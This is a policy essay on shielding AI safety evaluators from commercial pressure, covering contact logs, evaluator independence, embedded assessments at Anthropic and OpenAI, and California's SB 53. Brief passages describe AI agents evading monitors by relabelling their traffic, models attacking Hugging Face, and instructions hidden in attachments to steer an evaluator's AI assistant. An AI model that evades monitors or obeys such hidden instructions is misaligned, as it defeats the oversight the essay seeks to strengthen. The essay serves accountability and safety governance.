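| The model completed 7 of 40 break-ins (17.5 per cent). | The model completed 5 of 40 break-ins (12.5 per cent). | Five tasks were faulty. We repaired them and ran each once. See log entries 2 and 3. |
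| None | Before the repairs, the model used an exposed password in three tasks. | Real networks have this fault too. |

The second change keeps a detail that Anton might otherwise have dropped and that is useful to anyone deciding which customers should get the network tools.

The chief executive receives both findings, the table of changes, the log and the chief risk officer's recommendation. If she doesn't follow the recommendation, she writes down why. OpenAI already commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable. The channel would add a record of who tried to change the evaluators' minds and whether they succeeded.

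All this takes Ruth and Anton one working week. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a major model comes out about every 110 days, so a week is about 6 per cent of the cycle. Losing that time matters, especially if a competitor is about to launch, and OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases. But Anton would have needed some of that week to repair the tasks anyway.

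A serious flaw would take longer to fix. Schuett thinks internal auditors might have delayed GPT-4 by weeks or months if they had found one in OpenAI's methods. He argues that such a delay can also be in the company's interest. His example is Google's chatbot Bard, which made mistakes in a public demonstration before the share price of Google's parent company fell by 9 per cent.

### What goes in the contact log

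Each entry needs these fields:

- **Times.** When the contact happened, and when someone entered it. An entry made a week late is weaker evidence.
- **Sender.** Who made the contact, and on whose behalf. An assistant who passes on a vice-president's wishes has to name the vice-president.
- **Recipient and route.** Who received it, and whether it came as a submission, in a meeting, by phone or in the lift.
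- **Request.** Whether the sender wants a different scope, method, deadline or wording, or a re-test.
- **Content.** The full message or, for a conversation, the listener's summary. The log keeps the original even if someone removes a remark before it reaches the evaluator, as compliance officers tried to do at S&P.
- **Evidence.** The files the sender supplied, including every test run.
- **AI involvement.** Whether an AI system wrote or sent the message.
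- **Answer and effect.** What the evaluator replied, when, and which words in the finding changed.
- **Correction.** The sender's own version, if it differs. Drug companies have a similar right to object to the regulator's minutes.

The log has no field for the sender's shares or bonus, because listeners seem to make poor use of such disclosures. It also has no box marked "improper", because ticking it would mean accusing a colleague, and Anton would probably do that too rarely. Instead, he records what happened and Nadia decides how to classify it.

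Nobody should be able to rewrite an entry in the contact log. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends write-once storage for the transcripts of AI agents, so that investigators can rely on them. The same storage would suit the log, with corrections added below the original entry.

### A week of entries

Here is the log for Ruth's launch. Anton filed his first finding at nine on Monday morning.

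| No. | Happened / entered | Contact | Content | Answer and effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three weeks earlier / same day | Ruth to Anton, comment on the test plan | Leave out break-ins, because the launch version has no network access. | Declined. People could connect it themselves. The finding mentions the request. |
| 2 | Mon 17:40 / automatic | Ruth to Anton, submission | Three successes relied on an exposed password. Attached: the task logs and her team's two runs of the ten practice tasks (one and three successes). | Accepted. The team will check all 40 tasks. |
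| 3 | Tue 14:00 / 16:30, from the minutes | Leila to Anton, meeting | Two failures followed a tool crash. | Accepted. The team repairs and re-runs five tasks. The count falls from 7 to 5. |
| 4 | Wed 18:15 / 18:40 | Vice-president to Anton, phone, off-channel | Asked him to leave out the two crashed tasks. Added that people would remember who held this up. | Anton refused and told him he would log the call. No effect. Correction, Thursday: the vice-president writes that he only asked whether the plan covered those tasks. |
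| 5 | Thu 01:10 to 01:50 / automatic | Ruth's AI assistant to Anton, eleven messages | Eleven objections to the scoring of one task. | Anton asked Ruth for a single message that she had read herself. No effect. |
| 6 | Fri 09:30 / automatic | Ruth to Anton, fact check | One network had three servers, not four. | Corrected. The count stays the same. |

Entry 4 is Anton's summary of the call, and the vice-president disputes it, so it doesn't prove that the vice-president threatened anyone. But Anton wrote it 25 minutes after the call, before he knew whether it would matter, which makes it better evidence than what either man might recall a year later. If three evaluators log similar calls from the same vice-president, his explanation becomes harder to believe.

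Leila's contact is in the log too, because someone who wants to stop a launch can mislead an evaluator as easily as someone who wants it to go ahead. Recording only Ruth's side would also make the people on that side look like suspects.

Commercial staff may respond to the log by making their real arguments where they won't be recorded, such as in the lift. The company can discourage this by requiring both people in a conversation to log it and by treating late entries leniently. Anton must also link every change in a finding to a log entry or to a fault his own team discovered, so a change with neither would stand out. These measures would not catch an evaluator who softened the first finding because of a remark over lunch. A colleague who re-scores a random sample of tasks might notice a wrong count but probably wouldn't notice a missing sentence.

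People may also write less honestly in a contact log if they expect a lawyer to read it. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that its internal culture put growth and rapid development before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In a post that month, OpenAI said it holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. A state's lawyers would want a contact log in a case like that. Ruth may then leave out a doubt about her own evidence, and Anton may replace a frank answer with "noted".

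The company could send every entry through its lawyers in the hope of keeping the log confidential in court, but the lawyers would then effectively edit the log, and Nadia and the board might see less of it. Short, factual entries would be better. They may embarrass the company in one lawsuit but protect it in another. For example, the drug regulator could not show that all its talks with Biogen about Aduhelm were proper, because it had not recorded them all.

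A useful rule for copies that leave the company comes from the outside evaluator Apollo Research, whose terms with OpenAI thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

### Who appoints, pays and removes evaluators

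The log won't help much if the vice-president in entry 4 also decides Anton's bonus. Schuett discusses auditors' independence but not evaluators' pay, so most of the protections below come from other fields.

| Decision | Who makes it | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing the head of evaluation | The chief risk officer proposes and the board's safety committee approves | Internal auditors' reporting line to the board |
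| Pay | A committee without anyone responsible for launches, which records its reasons | FINRA's rule for research analysts |
| Bonus | The same committee, with nothing that depends on a release | Proposed terms for embedded assessors |
| Promotion | The chief risk officer, without comments from product managers | The investment banks' settlement |
| Removal | The board's safety committee, for good cause and after a hearing | Administrative law judges |

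Shares are harder to deal with. AI companies often pay staff partly in stock, and Anton's shares gain value if launches go well. Paying him only in cash would remove that motive, but the company might then lose him to a competitor that offers both. As a compromise, the company could bar evaluators from selling shares for some months after a launch they evaluated, so that they bear some of the loss if the model causes trouble.

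The rule on removal protects the company as well as its evaluators. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company's investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and OpenAI insisted that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the three warned their dismissal could discourage staff from speaking openly about risks. They addressed an open letter to the board members, the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, among others.

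An outsider can't tell who is right, because OpenAI investigated the matter itself and considers a public exchange unproductive. If a board committee had heard both sides before the dismissals and recorded its reasons, OpenAI could have cited that record instead of relying on its own word. The committee might well have agreed with the company.

Most developers would have to create some of these posts or describe them for the first time. Stelling and colleagues gave the frameworks a median score of zero for having an executive risk officer. Only Anthropic documented a similar role in detail. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. A company may have such people without mentioning them in its framework, but evaluators can't rely on them for protection if nobody has defined their powers.

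### A budget for the opposing case

Leila needs time, computing power and access to the same logs as Ruth. As a rough rule, if two engineers spend a day on Ruth's submission, Leila should also get two engineers for a day. The board's safety committee should set her budget, because a product division would be tempted to cut it.

Under Dewatripont and Tirole's theory, the company would pay Leila only if the decision went her way. A salary wouldn't tempt her to exaggerate, and it is probably enough if the company chooses someone who already doubts the model. The role should also rotate. An employee who argues against every launch for three years may become easy to ignore, and might struggle to get another job in the company.

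On some launches Leila will find nothing to report. The company should then let her say so in two lines rather than expect her to pad out a case, because the chief executive would learn to skip that page if it routinely listed far-fetched dangers.

### A route to the board

Outside directors work only part-time and mostly depend on what executives tell them. Schuett warns that executives may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. In his account, the chief risk officer reports to the board on the level of risk, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust those reports.

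In the invented company, Nadia reads the log every week and can take it to the board's safety committee without asking the chief executive. Anton also meets the committee four times a year with no executives in the room. The meetings need fixed dates, because if he had to request one, everyone would know something was wrong and some would guess who had complained.

Anton can also report the vice-president's phone call to Nadia. Schuett proposes internal audit as a contact point for whistleblowers, partly because it is independent of management and partly because sensitive information stays inside the company. Anton's complaint should go into a separate confidential file, and the log should record only the call.

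The cost of checking the channel is modest. Gomez and colleagues compare model audits with governance audits, which cover things like release gates, escalation and the power to override a decision. They rate model audits high on cost and on friction with launches, and governance audits low on both. Nadia can do most of her work with documents and interviews, and doesn't need access to the model's weights. Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must already make someone responsible for assessing their risk processes and reporting the results to the board or an equivalent body, though they can choose whom.

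Nadia may also become part of the problem. Schuett notes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people know both auditing and AI. Gomez and colleagues suggest combining an in-house head of audit with outside specialists, which would add expertise and perhaps a little independence.

### When the chief executive wants the launch

The chief executive of the invented company makes the release decision, and she may want the launch more than Ruth does. If the chief executive tells Anton that his method looks wrong, he hears it from the person who runs the company. If she then receives his revised finding and approves the launch, she has both argued for one side and made the decision.

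She can't avoid having an interest, because running the company well includes earning money. Taking every release decision away from her would leave those decisions to directors who know less about the product, so a better solution is to split the decision.

The chief executive still chooses among the options that meet the limit. With the count at 12.5 per cent, she may launch next week without the network tools or delay for three months to strengthen the safeguards. She may take the 50 million dollars into account, but she may not launch with the tools as they are. If she thinks the finding is wrong, she sends her argument in writing through the chief risk officer, stays out of the meeting and lets the board's safety committee decide whether the model meets the limit. If she thinks the limit itself is too strict, she can propose a change to the safety framework for later models.

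OpenAI's 2025 framework gives the chief executive more freedom, since leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. But according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese press summary, the company's September 2026 training guidelines have several senior people review the safety case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them should be able to veto the training run. Performance reviews for the leaders responsible for the run also cover the safety case and their response to any incident.

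Those guidelines don't cover releases, though a company could extend them to do so. thezvi would like many such vetoes over training, use and release, and would also give them to the board and technical staff so that one level of management doesn't hold all the power.

Giving the head of safety a veto also gives the chief executive a reason to appoint someone who will seldom object. A sharp critic who can only advise may be more useful than a veto holder who misses problems. A developer that grants the veto should therefore let its board choose the head of safety.

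Even the board may be unable to stand up to a popular chief executive. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but he soon returned, and some of them had to resign after criticism inside and outside the company. The split decision wouldn't necessarily stop a chief executive in such a company, but it would still help, because she would have to override a written limit openly, with the first finding already on file.

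### Colleagues who talk all day

Anton's evaluators and Ruth's engineers use the same tools and probably eat together. If they had to log every conversation, they would soon stop logging them altogether. The Aduhelm review went wrong in a similar way, once frequent calls between the regulator and the company no longer felt like meetings.

Whether a conversation is logged should depend on its subject. The log should include anything about a pending evaluation's scope, method, timing, result or wording, but not a conversation about a slow server. Most of the discussion can happen in a shared chat room that saves messages automatically, and the evaluator can record any other relevant conversation in one line. If she has 20 of these conversations in a busy week and each entry takes two minutes, she would spend 40 minutes on the log.

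Evaluators should be free to ask anyone anything. When an evaluator asks an engineer how the new filter works, he is gathering evidence, and the engineer shouldn't need permission to answer. If she adds that the test is unfair, she is arguing, and that part goes in the log.

Restricting whom evaluators can talk to would do more harm. In November 2026, OpenAI admitted four outside groups as embedded assessors, including Apollo Research. Under Apollo's arrangement, if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that employees "help you find your blind spots", and that none of the assessors could read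 the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

An in-house evaluator already has the access that Von Arx wants for outsiders. If a channel removed that access to protect him from Ruth, he would be independent but badly informed.

### A fix that cannot wait

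Suppose that two months after the launch, criminals discover a phrase that switches off one of the model's safeguards. Engineers have a repair ready that evening, but waiting for a week of submissions and meetings would leave the fault open.

Restoring an earlier version or switching off a feature shouldn't require the channel if evaluators have already approved what remains in use. OpenAI, for example, restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025. Under its September 2026 guidelines, a training run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

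A repair that changes the model is riskier, because it may introduce a new fault. OpenAI's 2023 framework, since replaced, made the Safety Advisory Group responsible for a fast-track process for emergencies. In the invented company, the evaluator on call and the chief risk officer can together approve a narrow repair after a short test. They log the request that night, and Anton's team then has five working days to evaluate the repair properly. If the team doesn't finish in time, the company withdraws the repair and switches off the affected feature until the evaluation is done.

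A competitor's launch or a promise to a large customer doesn't count as urgent, because waiting costs the company money but doesn't expose anyone to a danger the company could have removed. Ruth will be tempted to call such things urgent, so Nadia should count how often staff use the fast track. If they used it for eight of the last 20 changes, either the product is very unstable or the company is bypassing its own channel.

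### Arguments from an AI agent

The rules for AI agents are based more on reasoning than on evidence. Ruth may let an AI system draft her submission, as she might ask a colleague for help, but she has to read it, sign it and answer questions about it at the meeting. If she can't explain a point without going back to the system, Anton can reasonably set that point aside.

Volume is a bigger problem than style. An agent could produce 50 plausible objections in an hour. If Anton needs 20 minutes to answer each, he will spend about two working days on them, and he might concede a few just to finish. Ruth may therefore make at most five points, in order of importance. The limit also applies to Leila.

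An agent shouldn't contact evaluators on its own. If one does, as in entry 5, the log lists the person who set it to work as the sender. Otherwise a product manager could let an agent message Anton repeatedly and truthfully say that she had never spoken to him.

The model under evaluation should not help argue for its own release. It may have learned in training to say whatever gets approval, and Anton would be relying on its honesty while trying to find out whether it is honest. Ruth would have to use an older model, which may write a worse memo.

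Anton may also want AI help, for instance to summarise a long submission. But someone could hide an instruction in an attachment telling his assistant to play down a failed test, and Anton might never see it. He should read the five points himself and use the assistant only for tasks he can check, such as finding every crashed tool in the logs.

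## Are outside evaluators better protected?

Suppose Anton leaves for an independent evaluation group, and the developer invites him back to test its next model. The vice-president who phoned him no longer has any say over his salary or promotion, so a remark about who held up the launch would put much less pressure on him. But he now has to ask for logs he used to open whenever he liked. Leaving frees him from the most personal kinds of pressure, but the developer still controls what he sees, whom he meets, what he can publish and whether he is invited back.

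### What a separate employer changes

The developer could use any of these powers without threatening Anton. It might show him its own test results but give him no way to run his tests. It might agree to an assessment of break-ins that leaves out how staff monitor the model. If he finds something awkward, confidentiality terms may stop him from publishing the evidence, and if the company has a right to review his draft, its lawyers can argue over every sentence. His group may also want another contract. The pollution auditors in Gujarat also had separate employers, but many reported false readings while the factories chose and paid them.

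Anton may even hope to work for the developer again. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that nuclear regulators, bank supervisors and auditors deal with this through cooling-off periods, which make people wait before joining a company they have assessed. It warns that the same rule could make AI evaluators harder to recruit, because so few people have the expertise.

How much an evaluator depends on the developer varies with the type of test. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested models remotely before release. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes such work from GPT-4 onwards. For GPT-5, outside teams looked at deception and offensive cybersecurity, among other things. A remote tester needs little more than a working connection to the right model, but she can't check how the company controls the models its own staff use. Embedded assessors can check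 this, and can find out the most overall, because they work with the developer's systems and staff. But they need the developer's cooperation every day, which gives it the most ways to limit their work.

### Three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI

METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. One staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. The monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so an agent could avoid them entirely by changing a single setting to relabel its traffic. METR also found a bug that left some agents' calls unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed in less than 24 hours.

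METR wrote that some of the weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems, so a remote tester would probably have missed them. The pilot is good evidence that embedded assessors can find real problems, but weaker evidence that they are well protected. Anthropic acted quickly on serious findings, so the pilot didn't show what would happen if the company refused to act, and METR's public report describes no formal procedure for escalating a finding in that case.

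The investigators who went to OpenAI that summer had a harder job. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the company brought in two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had only two days on site at first. OpenAI later agreed to two more visits so the investigators could clarify questions and address limitations in earlier versions of their report. That made six days on site, or at most 18 days' work between the three of them.

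According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, METR's report on the investigation acknowledged that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. It also acknowledged that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones considers the study incomplete. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the investigators' own account supports the same conclusion.

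OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. The published report explains what access the investigators lacked and how much the redactions matter. These details help readers decide how much to trust each conclusion, but they can't replace evidence the investigators never saw.

OpenAI deserves credit for extending the visit, but it could have refused. Investigators who expect to ask for a third visit have a reason to keep their second draft polite, even if nobody at the company has hinted that they should.

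### Promises of employee-like access

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, he promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. Under his proposal, the company could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or commercially sensitive material and other people's confidential information, but it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

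This is a strong promise about access, although a company could interpret "commercially sensitive" very broadly. As the paper describes it, the pledge also leaves open who would choose and pay the evaluators, and whom they could alert if Anthropic ignored them.

Sam Altman then promised employee-like access at OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. ITPro reports that OpenAI said the work supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. thezvi noticed that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge and took this as a sign that the company was backing away from it.

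The four have different jobs:

- Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If all six work full time, that is roughly 500 days' work.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on further agreement about its scope.
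- Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.
- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

All four may publish findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information, according to Boise State Public Radio. Other terms differ. In the table, "not reported" marks points that press accounts of the agreements leave out. OpenAI's announcement includes shared protocols on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, which may cover some of these points.

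| Assessor | Who pays | Who sets the scope | What OpenAI can cut | Whom the assessor may alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Not reported | Both sides agree on claims, models and periods | Confidential information, but not a finding because it is unfavourable | Not reported |
| METR | Not reported | METR sets priorities within one training run and the agreed access | Confidential information | Not reported |
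| Transluce | No fee; OpenAI covers computing costs | Both sides agree on the subject; OpenAI decides on extra access | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | OpenAI's executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Goodfire | Not reported | Not reported | Confidential information | Not reported |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest terms. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Publishing the refusals is a useful protection because OpenAI has to consider how each one will look to readers.

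The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, because if the worst behaviour appears in a model that OpenAI hasn't released, the public won't learn about it from Transluce. But the Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted report, and Transluce can take disputes about its working conditions straight to that committee. Transluce therefore has a clearer route past the executives than OpenAI's 2025 framework gives members of the company's own Safety Advisory Group.

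Goodfire's position is less clear, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Refusing that much money suggests some independence, but a company that a developer may want to buy has more reason to please that developer than a nonprofit that takes no fee.

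OpenAI's Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That may be true, but it isn't what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its statement is better evidence than the complaints of OpenAI's critics, because Transluce negotiated the terms and wants the partnership to continue.

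None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, as thezvi points out. All four could therefore go well without showing whether an executive had pressured an in-house evaluator. OpenAI and Transluce intend to hold a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027. It may come closer to showing this, since OpenAI plans to share information on how test results affect its release decisions.

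### When an employee tells an assessor something

An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI bars Apollo from publishing information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo assessor that the monitors were off for a weekend in October. The assessor looks for a gap in the monitoring logs, and if she finds one, she has her own evidence. If the agreed access doesn't cover those logs, she asks OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

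The rule is reasonable up to a point, because the engineer might be wrong. But OpenAI also controls much of the evidence that could prove him right. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property. It also selects the employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI has agreed not to conceal data merely because it might be unfavourable, but if OpenAI refuses a request on security grounds, Apollo may have no way to check the reason.

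EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that OpenAI's limits on access might leave Apollo Research unable to determine whether the models can act against users. Researchers at Nightingale had raised the same worry. Even an inconclusive result could be informative if Apollo explains which missing evidence prevented a conclusion. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo do this, and Apollo considers this right essential to the pilot.

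### Continuous access, quarterly reports and escalation

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that embedded assessments be continuous. Developers change their models, tools and monitors so often that a finding can soon be out of date. The US nuclear regulator already keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and a US banking regulator has a permanent presence at the largest banks.

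One-off visits also let a developer choose when to be assessed. It may be more willing to invite assessors when it expects good results than when it most needs scrutiny. If continuous access isn't possible yet, the paper recommends regular reviews that end when the evaluators have enough evidence, with extra investigations after serious incidents. Transluce's six weeks and Apollo's four months are a start, but they fall short of that standard because their length is fixed.

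Permanent evaluators may grow too close to the people they evaluate, as the FDA's reviewers arguably did with Biogen. The paper suggests having colleagues who work outside the developer review the findings from time to time. It also suggests rotating evaluators, though each new one would have to learn the developer's systems from the beginning.

The paper calls for a detailed public report at least every quarter, covering methods, evidence, uncertainties and recommendations that the developer hasn't yet addressed. Apollo plans two reports from its four months, which meets that minimum. Under the paper's proposal, the developer may redact sensitive information, but the evaluators control the text and state whether a redaction affects their conclusions. The developer should then publish a timetable for the recommendations it accepts and its reasons for rejecting the others, so an executive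 who ignores a finding would have to defend that choice in public.

The paper also considers an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learns that an assessment took place. Some companies might not agree to an assessment without one. But an assessor who knows that the company can block the report has a strong reason to soften it, so the clause would undo much of the protection.

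The paper proposes that a named senior employee be formally responsible for reviewing the findings and overseeing the response. Serious or unresolved problems should go to the board or another oversight body. This matters because, as the paper acknowledges, the senior employee may want to play down a bad result or may lack the authority to act on it. As assessments mature, the paper proposes that the worst cases go to a government body if everyone inside the company has failed to deal with them.

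These proposals rest on two short engagements and comparisons with older industries, so nobody knows how well they would work at an AI developer. They also depend on developers volunteering, except where the law requires an outside audit.

### Three safety researchers lose their jobs

OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026, after Altman's promise and before the November agreements. The dispute was about information leaving the company, not commercial staff trying to change a finding, but two of the three say they were dismissed partly because of their contact with outside evaluators.

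Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni worked on keeping AI models monitorable, which partly means that people can still read their reasoning. In September an article claimed that the new Astra model's design improved its performance but made its reasoning harder to see. OpenAI reportedly suspected a leak.

According to the *Wall Street Journal*'s account, as relayed by Free Press Journal, OpenAI's security team then called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team reportedly found that some of them had been using disappearing messages to communicate with an outside safety researcher. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Greenblatt, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack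 at OpenAI that summer.

The three deny wrongdoing. They say they didn't leak to The Information or deal with outsiders beyond the scope of their jobs, according to Financial Express. They also give different accounts of what OpenAI told them:

- Korbak says the company told him that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He replied that talking to METR was his job, Scripps News reports.
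- Wang says OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email inbox. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. She says she later opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately.
- Balesni says OpenAI dismissed him for speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

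In an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the researchers wrote that Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They said board members and executives had supported his work. They called the Hugging Face investigation unprecedented and said the company was writing internal policies while it was under way. They also said former colleagues were now afraid to speak and unsure what they could discuss with outside experts. The researchers urged OpenAI to admit outside assessors as promised and to keep its models monitorable.

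OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October. They cited clear policies on sensitive information, denied that safety concerns played any part, and alleged a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They gave no details of the breach because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private. They said the company would continue to forgive good-faith mistakes and that contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready. They also agreed that keeping models monitorable needs a commitment from the whole industry.

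The main factual disagreement is whether the policies were clear when the researchers acted. OpenAI could help settle that by publishing the rules that applied in August and September, without revealing anything about the three people. The reported disappearing messages don't settle it, because people use them for ordinary privacy as well as to hide misconduct, and neither side can easily prove what the deleted messages contained.

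Earlier dismissals can also make employees more cautious. In April 2024 OpenAI fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. According to Free Press Journal, he disputed the allegation and said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

### Asking permission or keeping a record

OpenAI has a good reason to control what its staff tell outsiders. If the design of an unreleased model reaches a competitor through an assessor, the company can't make it secret again. But a rule that protects secrets can also keep assessors from learning about the safety problems they are supposed to find.

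Suppose Leila, who wrote the case against Ruth's launch, discovers that the company has switched off a monitor to save money. Anton now works outside the company and Leila isn't on his approved list, so he has to involve the company before they can talk properly, as with Apollo. She has also just seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over contact with outsiders. She may well decide to say nothing, even if OpenAI's account of those dismissals is correct.

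An approved list at least tells employees who may talk, which addresses part of the letter's complaint about unclear rules. Korbak wants more than a list. Boise State Public Radio reports that after the November announcement, he argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access instead of being "hired to do a specific job".

A developer could instead list the subjects that staff may not discuss with assessors, such as the design of unreleased models, and let any employee talk about the rest. Ruth's attempts to change Anton's finding would still go in the contact log under her name. Anton's group would keep Leila's warning in a confidential file. Her managers couldn't read it, but an investigator could later check whether she had given away a secret.

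## Which rules and penalties reach pressure at AI developers today?

When the vice-president told Anton that people would remember who held up the launch, he probably broke no law written for AI. Two American laws specifically cover the most advanced models: California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Neither makes it an offence to pressure a safety evaluator, nor does the EU's AI Act. By contrast, a supervisor at an aircraft manufacturer who berated an inspector could face a small personal fine.

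Laws outside those three texts can also apply to pressure. Threatening violence is a crime at an AI company, as it is anywhere else, and other states may have employment or fraud rules that cover particular cases. The AI statutes can also apply indirectly, if pressure leads a company to break its own safety framework, publish something false or punish an employee who objected.

### Breaking one's own framework

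The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its strictest duties on large frontier developers. These are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and comply with it.

The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding on a release, uses outside assessors, and makes sure that staff follow the process. The state doesn't dictate what the company writes on these topics. If a company promised in its framework that product managers would never contact an evaluator outside official channels, a single phone call could put it in breach of the law. OpenAI's framework under this law, the Frontier Governance Framework, has no such rule, so the same call wouldn't breach that framework.

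Each specific promise therefore exposes a company to legal risk, which gives it a reason to make vague ones. Not For Private Gain thinks OpenAI has already done this. It calls the company's Frontier Governance Framework a watered-down version of the older Preparedness Framework and notes that only the newer one exposes OpenAI to penalties under SB 53. For example, the older framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a threshold, while the newer one mentions only the group's recommendations. OpenAI explains that the older framework covers practices that go beyond what the law requires. California could argue that the newer framework includes the older decision procedure because it refers readers to the older framework for "additional detail", but that would be a weak basis for a penalty.

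A company can also change its framework. SB 53 requires it to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but doesn't make it wait before acting on the change. It could therefore loosen a rule and launch a model under the looser rule before publishing the change or the justification.

### Publishing something false

The ban on false statements comes closer to covering Anton's work. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results before or when it releases a new model. Suppose the vice-president's call had persuaded Anton to drop the two crashed tasks and report 4 break-ins out of 40. If the company had then announced that the model met its limit, it would have made a false statement about a catastrophic risk.

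But SB 53 exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The employee who wrote the summary may not have known that anyone had pressured Anton. The company would say it acted in good faith, and a court would have to decide whether the vice-president's knowledge counted as the company's.

If Anton refuses and reports the right number, the company publishes nothing false, so it hasn't broken this rule. In the S&P case, an attempt to influence the rating was enough for a violation. SB 53 may miss pressure that an evaluator resisted, which is also the pressure he is most likely to report.

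Proof could also be a problem. SB 53 requires a company that redacts a published document to keep the unredacted version for five years, but it doesn't require the company to keep Anton's first finding or the messages that persuaded him to change it.

SB 53 sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for it, and the company pays it, not the vice-president. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption while considering the bill. The law also gives nobody the power to stop or reverse a release.

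California is not known to have collected a penalty under the law. Not For Private Gain mentions unproven claims that OpenAI broke the state's AI safety laws when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Punishing someone who reports

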